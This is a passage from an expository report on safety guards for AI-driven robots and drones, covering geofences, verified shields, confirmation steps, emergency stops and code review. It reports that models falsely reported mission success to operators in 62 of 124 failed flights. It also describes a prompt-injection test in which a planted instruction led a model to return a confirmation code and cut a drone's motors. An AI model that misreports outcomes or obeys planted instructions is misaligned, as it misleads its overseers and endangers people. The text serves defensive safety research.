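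An optional guard blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 metres. With the reaction and braking figures from the separation example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.25 metres to stop. The guard could therefore prevent a collision with a wall, but it would act too late to prevent one with a person walking towards the robot.

### DroneServer's geofence

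DroneServer checks every target against a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross. One simulated mission instructed the models to fly the aircraft to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the fence. In 110 trials with 11 models, no aircraft left the permitted zone. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server rejected the command in the other 62.

Only those 62 trials tested the fence. If they count as independent, the formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the fence's failure rate. Because the fence is a fixed rule, repeating one order is a weaker test than trying different kinds of target, such as points just beyond the boundary. When the models flew the same mission through an older server without a fence, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

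The fence has two important gaps. It is two-dimensional, with a separate limit on altitude, and it cannot check commands that another program sends directly to the autopilot. Testing also uncovered faults in the safety software itself, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. Ramos Silva and Burke then fixed the check.

Another safeguard, a confirmation step for dangerous commands, failed. Before cutting the motors, for example, the server sends the model a warning with a one-time code, and it runs the command only if the model returns the code. In one mission, Ramos Silva and Burke planted an instruction in the model's input to cut the motors. Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the simulated aircraft was on the ground each time.

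A generated program could return such a code automatically, without the model reading the warning. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore recommend a confirmation that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button the operator presses, but they have not built one.

### FEARL's verified shield

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested a guard on a real Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm. Their system, FEARL, controls the robot with neural networks rather than generated code. A large network interprets the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small one. The small network also receives distances from a laser scanner and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or drive forward.

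The small network is simple enough to analyse before the robot moves. Verification software searches for regions of the small network's inputs where the network never chooses a forbidden action, such as driving forward with an obstacle close ahead, whatever numbers the large network sends. For the real robot, these regions made up 77.1% of the possible inputs. The guarantee is statistical, with 97.6% confidence that the network could choose a forbidden action in at most 0.5% of these regions by volume.

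While the robot drives, it executes actions in the certified regions without a check. Elsewhere, a *shield* checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. The 77.1% is a share of all possible sensor readings, not driving time, because a robot meets some readings far more often than others. On the real robot, the shield was active in 7.8% of steps.

The robot succeeded in 11 of 18 episodes with the shield and 11 of 18 without it. It had collisions in five of the episodes without the shield and in none with it. If the shield made no difference, all five would fall in the unshielded group only about 2% of the time, so the shield probably reduced collisions. With only 18 shielded episodes, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%.

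A shield can also make the robot worse at its task. In one simulated test, a shield removed all collisions but lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.

The runtime shield would be easier to apply to a generated program than the certificate, because the verification requires a small network to analyse. The shield could still act only on what its sensors measure. For example, a scanner near the floor would not detect a table edge at the height of the bottle robot's arm.

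### Testing a program together with its guard

Testing a program behind a guard measures the program and the guard together. All four models in the ROSClaw tests had zero executed violations, although Llama 4 Maverick triggered the guard almost five times as often as GPT-5.2. Someone who watched only the robot's motion would not notice the difference. If the guard missed one violation in a hundred, the robot with Llama 4 Maverick would probably break the rules several times as often as the robot with GPT-5.2.

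The test result should therefore include the number of blocked commands and the guard's version and settings. A program that passes with a speed cap of 1 metre per second may fail with a cap of 2. Removing the guard because it blocked nothing in 50 runs would be a mistake, since the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

A guard can also cause failures. In ROSClaw, 19% of failures came from agents that kept sending the same blocked command. GPT-5.2 sent a blocked command in response to 12% of adversarial prompts, compared with 9% when it was told the speed limits in advance, a difference small enough to be chance.

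### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the motors is the quickest way to stop a drone, but a drone in flight will fall. A robot arm that loses power may sag, and a gripper may drop what it holds. If the bottle robot has trapped someone's hand against the table, freezing in place keeps the hand trapped.

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop may trigger protective movements, such as backing away from a trapped hand. A held object must not fall, and a stopped part must not drift into a dangerous position.

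DroneServer never blocks or delays an emergency landing or a return to the launch point. If its information about the aircraft is out of date, it refuses commands that start a motion but still accepts those that bring the aircraft back safely.

Restarting a robot after a protective stop is also risky. Suppose a stop interrupts the bottle program's first arm movement, and `go_to_pose` returns an error code that the program ignores. When somebody restarts the robot, the program continues with the next line and lowers the hand from a position that no test covered. The first hardware runs should include deliberate stops at several points to check that the program either recovers or ends.

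### What people miss when they review a program

The ABB case study gives direct evidence of how well experienced engineers find faults in robot code. For *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, an automation company, on two days eight weeks apart. The engineers had used ABB's simulation software for 7 to 14 years. On each day they did half of their tasks with a coding agent and half without. One engineer missed the second day.

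The engineers finished 4 tasks in time with the agent and 14 without it. Three of the 4 were the same repetitive job of writing movement routines between many pairs of positions. The agent was Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model that ran on the company's own server because customers' code was confidential. A stronger model might have done better, but the engineers also asked the agent to make every trivial change, and in long conversations it moved away from solutions that had been correct.

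In one task, engineers had 30 minutes to find planted errors in a program, including six logic errors. Across both days, engineers working alone missed 5 of 24 logic errors, and those working with the agent missed 13 of 18. These totals come from only seven attempts, so they are weak evidence about the agent, but they show that people who know the language and the robots can overlook faults in code even when they know it contains some. The engineers also noted that the agent had access only to the code, not to the real conditions around the robot.

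Reviewers need to see the robot's motion and the recorded measurements as well as the code and the model's summary. Across the 124 failed flights in Ramos Silva and Burke's study, the model wrongly reported mission success to the operator 62 times.

Approval also has to apply to one exact version of a program. Li and colleagues describe a system for trapped-ion physics experiments in which a command reaches the equipment only if it has an authorisation token tied to the command's exact contents. The system issues the token after a successful simulated run or an operator's approval, and any later edit to the command invalidates the token.
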